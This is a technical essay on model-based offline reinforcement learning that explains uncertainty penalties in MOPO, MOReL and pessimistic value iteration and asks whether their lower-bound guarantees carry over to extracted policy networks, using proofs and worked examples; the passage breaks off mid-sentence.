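# Whether pessimism in model-based offline reinforcement learning survives policy extraction

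## Offline reinforcement learning, uncertainty penalties and policy extraction

Offline reinforcement learning means learning how to act from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment that produced it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, taking actions and adjusting to the rewards it receives. Trial and error is a bad way to learn to treat patients or drive a car, but hospitals and vehicle fleets hold years of records of people doing both. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare such records to the training set in supervised learning, because the algorithm must learn a good policy from them before anyone deploys that policy.

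Model-based methods fit a simulator (a "dynamics model") to the data and then search for behavior that earns high reward in the simulator. The simulator is unreliable where data are sparse, so many of these methods add pessimism, which means using a lower estimate of a plan's return where the data leave that return uncertain. But people usually deploy a neural network that maps each state directly to an action, without using the simulator or the pessimistic estimates. Turning a value function or planner into such a direct policy is called policy extraction, and it is not obvious that the resulting policy remains cautious.

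### The basic objects

Reinforcement learning usually models an environment as a Markov decision process, a tuple $M=(S,A,T,r,\mu_0,\gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

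A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects, and the usual goal is to make the expected return as high as possible:

$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation for a run that starts in $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expectation for a run that starts in $s$ with action $a$. The Bellman equation ties them together:

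$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[V^\pi(s')\right].$$

Many algorithms use this equation as a training rule, moving the estimate at $(s,a)$ toward the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state $s'$. A network that learns $Q$ this way is called a critic. An error in the critic's value at $s'$ therefore affects its estimates for every state that leads to $s'$.

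The dataset is a collection of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. Whatever chose the actions (doctors, an older controller, a mixture of several) is the behavior policy. The dataset's support is the set of states and actions it covers. In a small finite environment one can count visits, but in a continuous one almost no state recurs exactly, so support depends on how near the data are and how well a model generalizes from them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) distinguishes data that cover everything any candidate policy would do from data that cover only what one good policy would do. Much of the theoretical case for pessimism is that it can work with the second, weaker kind of coverage.

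A policy that improves on the behavior policy has to act differently from it, so it will visit states in different proportions, and the data may barely cover some of those states. This mismatch is called distribution shift.

### Why optimizing against a model finds its errors

The problem appears even with one state and one decision, and *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) uses this case to isolate it. Each action has a true average reward, and the dataset contains noisy samples of that reward. If an action is picked before anyone looks at the data, the error in its sample average is zero on average, but for the action with the *highest* sample average the error is positive on average, because that action ranked first partly through favorable noise.

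For example, suppose one action is truly worth 0.5 and the dataset has a hundred samples of it. Nine other actions are worth 0, with one sample each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. About 96% of the time, at least one of the nine bad actions will look better than the good one. The chooser then picks a bad action because the data on it are scarce.

A dynamics model makes this worse because the optimizer can choose among whole sequences of actions. It favors the rollouts (simulated sequences of states and actions) that score best. If the model of a walking robot wrongly predicts that an odd leg position throws the body forward, training will push the policy toward that position. Levine and colleagues call this model exploitation. It requires only a search for high predicted reward and a model with some errors that inflate that reward.

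An online agent can correct a wrong prediction by acting on it. If it tries a leg position and falls over, the fall goes into the data for the next version of the model. Optimism about unfamiliar states can even help, because it sends the agent to places where the model needs correcting. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) points out that no such correction will arrive in the offline setting. The wrong prediction stays in the model throughout training, and more optimization only exploits it more thoroughly.

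### Four places to put the pessimism

Pessimistic methods rank options by a lower estimate of their value. In the example above, subtracting two standard errors from each sample average lowers the good action's estimate by 0.2 and the barely sampled actions' estimates by 2. The chance that a bad action ranks first then drops from 96% to about 10%. Online methods often add a bonus for uncertainty to encourage exploration, and Jin and colleagues observe that the offline penalty is the same term with its sign flipped. Where to subtract the penalty is a design choice, and at least four options are in use.

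MOPO (short for "model-based offline policy optimization") changes the reward. It replaces $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error at that state and action and $\lambda$ is a weight. The theory asks for an admissible penalty, one at least as large as the true error everywhere. The practical $u$ is a heuristic: MOPO trains an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a distribution over next states, and takes the largest spread that any of them predicts. Yu and colleagues say openly that this estimator has no guarantee behind it, and they leave $\lambda$ for the user to tune.

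A harsher option is to end the simulation. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sorts state-action pairs into "known" and "unknown". A pair is known if the model's predicted distribution over next states is guaranteed to be within a distance $\alpha$ of the true one. Nobody can check this directly, so the practical version declares a pair unknown when two networks in an ensemble disagree by more than a threshold. Any unknown pair leads to an absorbing state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward. Under MOPO's softer penalty, a policy can cross an uncertain region if the reward on the far side is large enough, whereas MOReL stops the policy at the first unknown pair. However, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the HALT state does not appear in the code released with MOReL. *Manifold-Constrained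 Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a version of this construction, in which the absorbing state gives zero reward.

The penalty can also go into the value estimate. Pessimistic value iteration, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, works backward from the last step of an episode. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a term $\Gamma(s,a)$, clips the result to the range of possible returns, and passes it back to the step before. In the version for small finite environments in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021), $\Gamma$ shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to the state-action pair. The arithmetic is close to MOPO's, since subtracting a term from the right-hand side of the Bellman equation amounts to subtracting it from the reward. But MOPO's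 $u$ has to cover error in the predicted next state, whereas $\Gamma$ has to cover error in the estimated value itself, so pessimistic value iteration doesn't need an explicit simulator. Conservative Q-learning, a model-free method, skips the uncertainty estimate altogether. Its training objective pushes down the critic's values for actions that score high and holds them up for actions in the data.

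The last option has no penalty term at all. Take a set $\mathcal{M}$ of models that are all compatible with the data, and choose the policy whose worst case over the set is best:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{M'\in\mathcal{M}} J_{M'}(\pi).$$

This is the maximin rule. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in its analysis of a MOReL variant, defines a set of models that the rule could use, containing every model whose error on the data is within some margin of the best model's. Jiang and Xie describe a similar rule for value functions. It keeps every candidate that roughly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data and scores a policy by the lowest return that any of them assigns to it. A worst case over models can be less severe than a local penalty, because the minimum has to come from one model that fits all the data. A local penalty is based on the worst error at each state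 separately, even when no single model could make all those errors.

### What is left at deployment

All four constructions specify how to score behavior during training, but not what the trained agent computes in a given state. Whether pessimism survives extraction depends more on that computation than on where the penalty is applied.

MOPO is easy to think of as a planner. MOReL's pseudocode even has a step named PLANNER, though Kidambi and colleagues allow ordinary policy training for that step and use it in their own experiments. MOPO's procedure is as follows.

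1. Train the ensemble of dynamics models on the dataset.
2. Pick states from the dataset and, from each, simulate a fixed number of steps, with the current policy choosing the actions.
3. At each simulated step, compute $u(s,a)$, subtract $\lambda u(s,a)$ from the predicted reward, and store the transition.
4. Update the policy on a mixture of stored and real transitions with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a critic and a policy network side by side.
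5. Repeat from step 2.

The penalty is used only at step 3. The final output is the policy network, which maps a state to a distribution over actions. Once deployed, the network runs without the penalty, simulation or the critic, so any caution in its actions must come from its weights.

Pessimistic value iteration retains more of its pessimism after policy extraction. In state $s$, its greedy policy takes the action with the highest pessimistic value, so the agent needs those values to act. When the values are linear in known features of the state and action, the uncertainty penalty is an explicit formula in those features, and the agent can evaluate it even at a state that nobody has visited. If a critic network replaces the formula, the agent still compares values before acting, but at unfamiliar states those values are the network's extrapolations.

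A run-time planner keeps using the dynamics model, and any uncertainty penalty, after training. In model-predictive control, the common form, the agent searches over short action sequences in the model, carries out the first action of the best one, and searches again from the resulting state. If the score includes a penalty, the agent recomputes it for every candidate at every step. This is slow, and a natural way to save computation is distillation, which involves running the planner on many states, recording its choices, and training a network to copy them. Like MOPO's policy, the distilled network then acts using only its weights, but it learned from a planner's choices at a particular set of states rather than from penalized rewards.

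### Two senses of "survives"

Write $Q^-(s,a)$ for the pessimistic value of an action. The extraction gap at a state is

$$\text{gap}(s)=Q^-\big(s,a_{\text{plan}}(s)\big)-Q^-\big(s,\pi(s)\big),$$

the pessimistic value of the planner's choice minus that of the extracted policy's choice. (MOPO has no separate planner, so there the comparison is with the action that a full search in the penalized model would pick.)

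"Pessimism survives" could mean that the lower bound still holds, i.e. that the extracted policy's return in the penalized model, $J_{\tilde M}(\pi)$, is no higher than its return in the real environment, $J_M(\pi)$. Both returns are averages over everything the policy does from its usual starting states. It could also be a local claim that the policy acts cautiously at each state it might reach, so that the gap between the two returns is small there.

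A policy can have a valid lower bound on its return without being cautious at every state, and vice versa. Suppose the policy reaches some state in one episode in a thousand and there takes a reckless action that reduces the return by 50 units. The average return falls by only 0.05, and a valid lower bound accounts for that loss. Even a policy that is reckless everywhere can have a valid lower bound, though a very low one. Conversely, suppose the network copies a pessimistic planner exactly, so that the gap is zero at every state, but $u$ underestimates the model's error. The policy is then as cautious as the planner, but its real return can still fall below the supposed bound. Levine and colleagues similarly distinguish a variant of conservative Q-learning whose critic is a lower bound at every state and action from one whose critic is a lower bound only on average under the current policy.

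The local sense also requires specifying which states it covers. MOPO's rollouts start from states in the dataset and run for a fixed number of steps, and a distilled network gets targets only at states where someone ran the planner. The deployed policy may reach other states in the real environment. Yu and colleagues warn that without reliable uncertainty estimates the policy may "behave unpredictably" in a situation it has not met. Better estimates may not be enough, because even a perfect $u$ directly affects the policy only at the states where training evaluates it. At other states, the policy's behavior depends on how the network generalizes.

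## The case that the guarantee carries over to the extracted policy

MOPO's guarantee rests on using a policy's return in the penalized model as a lower bound on its return in the real environment. This bound doesn't depend on how the policy computes its actions. If a planner and a network choose the same actions in the same states, they have the same return in each setting, so a bound that holds for one holds for the other. On this view, the user needs the penalty to find and check a good policy, but the deployed network can run without the penalty.

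An extracted policy rarely copies its planner exactly, so the argument needs a bound that holds for every policy, including the one the last training step produces. MOPO, MOReL and pessimistic value iteration all have such a bound.

### MOPO's lower bound

Let $M$ be the environment with true dynamics $T$, and let $\hat M$ be the same environment with the learned dynamics $\hat T$ in place of $T$. In the theory, the reward $r$ is known, so $M$ and $\hat M$ share it. $\tilde M$ is $\hat M$ with the penalized reward $r-\lambda u$.

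Yu and colleagues first work out how far a policy's return in $\hat M$ can be from its return in $M$. Imagine running $\pi$ in the model for the first $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on, and let $W_j$ be the expected return of this hybrid run. $W_0$ is the real return and $W_\infty$ is the return in the model, so

$$J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)=\sum_{j\ge 0}\left(W_{j+1}-W_j\right).$$

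The runs behind $W_j$ and $W_{j+1}$ differ in a single transition. Both follow the model up to some state and action. Then one draws the next state from $T$ and the other from $\hat T$, and after that both continue in the real environment, where the continuation from $s'$ is worth $V^\pi_M(s')$. The difference therefore depends only on

$$G^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[V_M^\pi(s')\right]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\left[V_M^\pi(s')\right],$$

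which is how much the model overstates the value of the next state. Adding up all the differences gives the telescoping lemma:

$$J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_M(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, G^\pi(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This equation is exact. The expectation is over states that $\pi$ reaches in the *model*, so computing it doesn't require knowing which states $\pi$ reaches in reality. But $V^\pi_M$ inside $G^\pi$ is the real value of everything $\pi$ does afterwards, including in states that the model never generates.

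$V^\pi_M$ is unknown, so the next step replaces $G^\pi$ with something larger that does not depend on it. If every reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, then the value of any policy in any state lies between $-c$ and $c$, where $c=r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Switching from $T$ to $\hat T$ can change the expectation of such a function by at most $c\,d(\hat T,T)$, where

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{|f|\le 1}\left|\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\right|.$$

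This $d$ is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under $P$ and $Q$. Yu and colleagues treat the two as equal, and the missing factor of 2 matters in the road example below. If values change smoothly from state to state, a distance that accounts for how far apart the states are can replace $d$, but Yu and colleagues usually prefer the version above because smoothness is generally impossible to verify.

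A penalty is admissible if $u(s,a)\ge d\big(\hat T(\cdot\mid s,a),T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$ at every state and action. Set $\lambda=\gamma c$. Then $\gamma|G^\pi|\le\lambda u$ everywhere, and the telescoping lemma becomes

$$J_M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\left(r-\gamma G^\pi\right)\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat T}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\left(r-\lambda u\right)\right]=J_{\tilde M}(\pi).$$

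The derivation uses only one fact about $\pi$, that its value lies between $-c$ and $c$, and this is true of every policy. The bound also holds for all policies at once, so $\tilde M$ does not overestimate the return of a policy chosen by optimizing in it, however thorough the search.

### How good the learned policy is

A lower bound is worth little if it is very low, and a penalty of a million would be admissible. So Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy MOPO finds is good compared with others. Let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ that $\pi$ accumulates in the model, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest return in $\tilde M$. For any other policy $\pi$,

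$$J_M(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\tilde M}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\tilde M}(\pi)\ =\ J_{\hat M}(\pi)-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)\ \ge\ J_M(\pi)-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The first step is the lower bound, and the second holds because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in $\tilde M$. The equality separates out the penalty. The penalty counts twice in the last step because the model may have *under*stated the return of $\pi$ by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. This is MOPO's main theorem (Theorem 4.4). The model was trained on the behavior policy's data, so $u$ should be small along that policy's trajectories, and $\hat\pi$ should do at least about as well as the behavior policy.

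Suppose extraction is imperfect, and the deployed network's return in $\tilde M$ is $\varepsilon$ below the maximum. Only the second step changes, and the guarantee gets worse by exactly $\varepsilon$, whether the shortfall comes from distillation, a small network or stopping training early.

The user can also estimate $J_{\tilde M}(\pi)$ before deployment by running the finished network in the penalized model. I think this is the best argument that the guarantee carries over. If the penalty is admissible, the network's real return is at least $J_{\tilde M}(\pi)$, however extraction changed the policy.

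An alternative is to evaluate the network on the logged data, without a model. Jiang and Xie describe the standard method, importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged episodes whose actions the new policy would have been likely to take. This method works poorly for long episodes. If the logging policy chose between two actions at random and the new policy is deterministic, only one episode in $2^H$ matches the new policy for all $H$ steps, so the number of episodes needed grows roughly as $2^H$, which is more than $10^{15}$ at 50 steps. Simulation in the penalized model avoids this problem, but only if the penalty is admissible.

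### MOReL's version

Kidambi and colleagues prove a similar bound for MOReL. Let $\hat M_p$ be the model in which every unknown state-action pair leads to HALT, and let HALT give $-R_{\max}$ at every step, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a reward. Then for any policy,

$$J_{\hat M_p}(\pi)\ \le\ J_M(\pi)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\mu_0,\hat\mu_0)+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha.$$

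$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, here between the true and estimated distributions of the starting state, and $\alpha$ is the largest model error on known pairs. The unknown pairs add nothing to the right-hand side, because no policy can earn less than $-R_{\max}$ forever. (The zero-reward absorbing state in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* is a worst case in this sense only if rewards are never negative.)

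The bound can be loose. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, returns lie between $-100$ and $100$, and the bound allows the pessimistic return to exceed the real one by almost 20 when the model error $\alpha$ is 0.001.

In the other direction, the pessimistic return can fall below the real one by the same two terms plus

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T_U}\right],$$

where $T_U$ is the time at which the policy first takes an unknown pair in the real environment. With the same numbers, this term is about 1.3 if the policy first does so at step 500, but 121 if it does so at step 50. MOReL can therefore miss a good policy that leaves the known region early. The bound on how far MOReL's final policy falls short of the optimal one contains this term for the optimal policy, along with a separate term $\epsilon_\pi$ for imperfect planning. As in MOPO's case, a policy that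 does slightly worse in the pessimistic model loses only that much of its guarantee.

In experiments, Kidambi and colleagues also trained a small policy network in the pessimistic model on four simulated walking and running tasks, and tracked its return in both that model and the real simulator. The pessimistic return followed the real one closely and never substantially exceeded it. Without pessimism, performance on several tasks fell after a few hundred training steps. This is direct evidence that pessimism survives in the average-return sense, since the network acted without the detector of unknown pairs. But the code released with MOReL lacks the HALT state, so it is unclear how closely these runs matched the construction in the theorem.

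### Pessimistic value iteration

MOPO and MOReL assume that somebody can bound the model's error. Jin and colleagues give a setting in which the bound is a formula with a proof. They consider episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step $h$ the algorithm has a pessimistic estimate $\hat Q_h$, and $\hat V_h(s)$ is its highest value over actions. The error of the estimate is

$$\iota_h(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_h+\hat V_{h+1}(s')\right]-\hat Q_h(s,a),$$

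where the expectation uses the real environment. In words, $\iota_h$ is the true one-step backup minus the estimate, so a positive $\iota_h$ means that the estimate is too low.

The shortfall of the greedy policy $\hat\pi$ relative to the optimal policy $\pi^*$ then splits exactly into three parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=-\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]+\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]+\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*)-\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\right].$$

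The first part, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation, is the effect of choosing actions that look good because of noise, and it can be large when there is no penalty. The second part, intrinsic uncertainty, is the error along the optimal policy's path, and that path does not depend on the data. The third part, optimization error, is never positive when $\hat\pi$ is greedy.

Pessimism removes the first part. Suppose that the estimated backup, before subtracting $\Gamma_h$, is within $\Gamma_h$ of the true one at every state and action. After the subtraction, the estimate is too low by somewhere between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$, so $0\le\iota_h\le 2\Gamma_h$. (Clipping to the possible range of returns preserves this.) The first part is then at most zero, and

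$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ 2\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The bound is twice the penalty, summed along the path of the optimal policy. Poor data elsewhere do not make it worse. If transitions and rewards are linear in a known list of features $\phi(s,a)$, Jin and colleagues prove that

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

is large enough everywhere with high probability. $\Lambda_h$ adds up the outer products $\phi\phi^\top$ of the features in the data, plus the identity matrix, and $\beta$ grows with the number of features and the length of the episode. They also show that in the worst case no algorithm can improve on the resulting guarantee by more than a factor of about $\beta$. Few real problems come with a suitable list of features, so the proof doesn't cover MOPO's neural networks.

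The one-state case shows how much pessimism can help. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, by Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, measures coverage by a number $C^*$, the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. With $N$ samples, choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound loses at most about $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ in expected reward, up to a logarithmic factor. Choosing the action with the highest sample average has no such guarantee. For any $N$ of at least 500, there is a two-action problem on which it loses almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But pessimism is not always the best choice. If most of the data come from the best action, picking the most frequent action has an expected loss that shrinks exponentially with $N$, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single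 setting of their penalty is optimal both in this case and with more mixed data.

### A bound for any policy extracted afterwards

The result for $\hat\pi$ assumes that the agent compares pessimistic values before each action. Now let $\pi$ be any policy that someone extracts from those values, for example a network that imitates the greedy choices. In this notation, its extraction gap at step $h$ is

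$$\text{gap}_h(s)=\hat V_h(s)-\hat Q_h(s,\pi(s)).$$

Assume that $\hat Q_h$ never exceeds its true one-step backup on the states and actions that $\pi$ visits, i.e. that $\iota_h\ge 0$ there. At the first step,

$$\hat V_1(s_1)=\text{gap}_1(s_1)+\hat Q_1(s_1,\pi(s_1))\ \le\ \text{gap}_1(s_1)+\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\hat V_2(s_2)\right].$$

The real environment produces $s_2$. The same inequality applies to $\hat V_2(s_2)$, then to $\hat V_3(s_3)$, and so on until the episode ends and $\hat V_{H+1}=0$. By then the right-hand side contains all the rewards that $\pi$ really collects, plus all its gaps. Rearranging gives

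$$V^\pi_1(s_1)\ \ge\ \hat V_1(s_1)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi,T}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{gap}_h(s_h)\right].$$

So the extracted policy's true return is at least the planner's pessimistic value minus the expected sum of the gaps. (The exact identity behind this is a lemma that Jin and colleagues use to prove their three-part decomposition.) If the planner's pessimistic value is 70 and the network's average gap is 0.1 over 100 steps, the network's expected return is at least 60. With a valid $\Gamma_h$, the comparison with the optimal policy becomes

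$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\ \le\ 2\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h\right]+\sum_h\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\text{gap}_h\right].$$

The bound depends on the penalty along the optimal policy's path and the gaps along the extracted policy's path, both in the real environment. This makes it harder to use than MOPO's bound, because nobody can measure the gaps before deployment on states that only the real environment will produce, and a small imitation error on the planner's training states does not guarantee small gaps there. MOPO's bound avoids the problem by evaluating the finished network in the model.

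### A road with an unseen stretch

A small example shows how MOPO's bound can cover states that the model never generates. An agent chooses between two routes. The reward is undiscounted and comes only at the end, and every value lies between $-20$ and $20$, so $c=\lambda=20$.

| Route | Predicted value | $u$ | Score, $\text{value}-20u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known road | 6 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 10 | 0.35 | 3 |

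The planner takes the known road. In the model, this road always leads to its far end, which is worth 6, and the model correctly predicts what happens from there. In reality, the road has a 0.05 probability of leading instead to a slippery stretch, X, which is absent from both the data and the model's predictions.

The model and the real environment disagree about 0.05 of the probability, so the total variation distance between them is 0.05. Twice that is 0.1, which is exactly $u$. The penalty on the road is therefore admissible, and the road's real return should be at least 4 whatever the policy does at X. The worst it can do there is $-20$, which gives

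$$0.95\times 6+0.05\times(-20)=4.7.$$

The best the policy can do at X is 20, which gives 6.7. The bound of 4 holds either way, because the penalty of 2 allows for a drop from 20 to $-20$ with probability 0.05, and the real drop, from 6 to $-20$, is smaller. If $u$ were the total variation distance itself, the road would score 5, and a policy that did badly enough at X would break that bound.

Nobody had to compute a penalty at X or train the network there, because the penalty on the road, a state-action pair that the model visits, already allows for the worst possible behavior afterwards. The same holds if extraction goes wrong and the network takes the shortcut. Its gap is then 1, and its real return is at least 3, provided that 0.35 is admissible too. In the gap bound, by contrast, a bad choice at X counts with a weight of 0.05, because the policy visits X in the real environment.

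### MOPO's tests outside the data

In 2020, Yu and colleagues tested whether MOPO's policies could do well at tasks not shown in the data. They took logs of a simulated two-legged robot (HalfCheetah) learning to run forward and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping while running. They did the same for a four-legged robot (Ant), with rewards for running at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns.

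| Task | Best logged episode | MOPO | Same approach, no penalty | Best model-free method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | 1809 | 4017 | 2971 | 1070 |
| ant-angle | 2312 | 2531 | 14 | 2333 |

MOPO's networks beat the best logged episode on both tasks, by a wide margin on the first, without computing a penalty while acting. However, in further tests with the Ant, MOPO came close to the best logged episode at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90.

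These results show that such a network can go outside the data and still perform well. They are weaker evidence for the bound, because a policy can earn a high return that is still lower than its predicted return in the penalized model. The bound also requires an admissible penalty, and MOPO's practical $u$ has not been proven admissible. Yu and colleagues note that $\lambda$ should be larger than the theory's value if $u$ underestimates the error, and smaller if $u$ substantially overestimates it.

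One of MOPO's benchmark results fits the theory badly. On a dataset that mixes expert and weaker episodes of a hopping robot, a network trained only to imitate the data scored 112, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert. MOPO scored 24, and the same approach without the penalty scored 56. MOPO's theorem bounds how far its policy can fall behind the imitator by $2\lambda\epsilon_u$, evaluated for the imitator, and this should be small for a policy that stays near the data. Either $u$ was large even near the data, or it was too small elsewhere, or training ended far from the best policy in the penalized model. If $u$ was too small, running the finished network in the penalized model would not have shown it, because that check relies on the same $u$.

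## The case that it holds only on the states used in training

MOPO's lower bound would hold even for a policy that behaved recklessly in every state outside its training, so one can accept the bound and still deny that pessimism survives in the local sense. On this view, the penalty makes a policy cautious only in the states where training applied it, and its behavior in other states depends on how the network generalizes.

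The reasoning is short. Extraction chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize an average loss over some set of training states:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{train}}}\left[\ell\big(s,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\right].$$

Two networks can choose the same actions in every training state but differ at some other state, where one brakes and the other accelerates. Their losses are equal, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor the one that brakes. The penalty doesn't change this, because it affects the loss only through values or planner choices at the training states. Which network training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimizer. Levine and colleagues likewise note that in supervised learning generally, low error on the training distribution doesn't guarantee low error on inputs from outside it.

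Even so, a policy that acts cautiously in every uncertain state used in training may well do the same in a new one, because networks tend to extend patterns from nearby inputs. But only experiments can establish this, since it doesn't follow from any property of the penalty.

### Three meanings of "never penalized"

A state can count as "never penalized" for three different reasons, and only one of them has to do with extraction.

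The planner may have visited the state and computed a $u$ close to zero, which is likely near the data, where the ensemble has trained on similar transitions. No caution was needed if that value is accurate. If it is too low, the planner is as overconfident as the network that copies it, so running the planner after deployment wouldn't help.

Or perhaps no rollout reached the state, so nobody computed $u$ there and the network never had a target that reflected it. The ensemble's predictions at that state might disagree strongly, and a planner run there could use the disagreement. In this case extraction does lose something the planner had.

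Finally, the planner may have computed a penalty that was the same for every action in a state. Subtracting the same number from every action's value leaves the best action unchanged. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that only the order of the values matters when an agent selects from a finite set of actions. A uniform penalty still helps by lowering the value of the whole state, which steers the planner away from it. But an agent already in that state picks the same action it would have picked without the penalty. A uniform penalty can also satisfy the theory, because Jin and colleagues require only that $\Gamma$ be large enough, and a constant equal to the largest possible error would qualify.

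A penalty that is merely very strong may have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues varied the penalty strength in conservative Q-learning on a simulated task of moving two cubes. The share of actions outside the range typical of the data was lowest at a strength of 2, while the success rate peaked at 10. Above 10, success fell and the actions came no closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that an excessive penalty pushes all values down together, which makes the critic worse at telling good actions from bad ones. Their interpretation rests on one task, but it fits the argument about ordering.

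### Ties in the tabular algorithm

Pessimistic value iteration in a small finite environment gives a clean example of a uniform penalty. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* has explicit rules for a state-action pair that does not appear in the data at step $h$. The estimated reward is 0, the estimated next state is uniformly random, and the penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=C\,H\,\log\frac{H\,|S|\,|A|}{\delta}.$$

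Here $\delta$ is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails, and $C$ is a constant. These rules don't depend on which action is being scored, so if the data contain no actions in state $s$, every action there has the same estimate and the same penalty. The penalty is larger than any possible return, so every score is negative and the algorithm raises it to zero. All the actions then tie, and the greedy policy can choose any of them.

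The algorithm's guarantee still holds because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so zero is a correct lower bound on the return of every action. The same paper has a variant for data that may miss parts of the optimal policy's path. It sends every unseen state-action pair to an absorbing state with zero reward. All actions in an unvisited state are again worth zero, and the guarantee adds a term for how often the optimal policy would reach unseen pairs.

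Ties can occur even where there are data. For a pair with $n$ visits, the penalty includes the term $14H\log(H|S||A|/\delta)/n$. In an environment with 10 steps and 100 state-action pairs, with $\delta=0.05$, this term is larger than 10 until the pair has 139 visits at that step, and no return can exceed 10. An action with 138 visits therefore gets the same score as one that nobody has tried. (The constant 14 comes from a proof, and a practical version would need a smaller one.)

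A better statistical penalty does not remove the tie at an unvisited state. The main penalty in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) adapts to how much the value of the next state varies, and the paper describes the cruder alternative, which shrinks as $H/\sqrt n$, as overly pessimistic. But that variance can't be estimated at a state with no visits. Linear features do help, because they let an agent in an unvisited state prefer an action that resembles ones in the data.

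### What each extraction method keeps

Even if the pessimistic values rank the actions correctly, how much of that ranking the policy network learns depends on the extraction objective. The three common objectives all average over stored states.

Advantage-weighted regression copies the actions in the dataset $D$, but gives more weight to the better ones:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[e^{\eta\,(Q^-(s,a)-V^-(s))}\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\right].$$

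The difference $Q^--V^-$ is the action's advantage over the policy's usual behavior in that state, and $\eta$ controls how strongly this advantage affects the action's weight. With $\eta=3$, an extra penalty of 2 on one action cuts its weight by a factor of about 400. A penalty shared by all actions in a state lowers $Q^-$ and $V^-$ equally, so it doesn't change the weights. The method never uses the value of an action that isn't in the data, and *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* gives this as its reason for using the method.

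The weights can lose their effect even on training states. They are always positive, so the objective always rewards making a logged action more likely, however bad the action is. In a continuous environment, nearly every logged state appears only once, with a single action. A flexible enough network can then raise the likelihood of every logged action at once, so the policy copies the data and the penalty has no effect. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and also notes that a few transitions with huge weights can dominate training and cause overfitting. *OGPO* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning robot policies, tested weighted regression as an alternative to the method's own extraction step. The resulting policies could imitate high-value actions but did not reliably suppress bad ones when the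 critic was imperfect.

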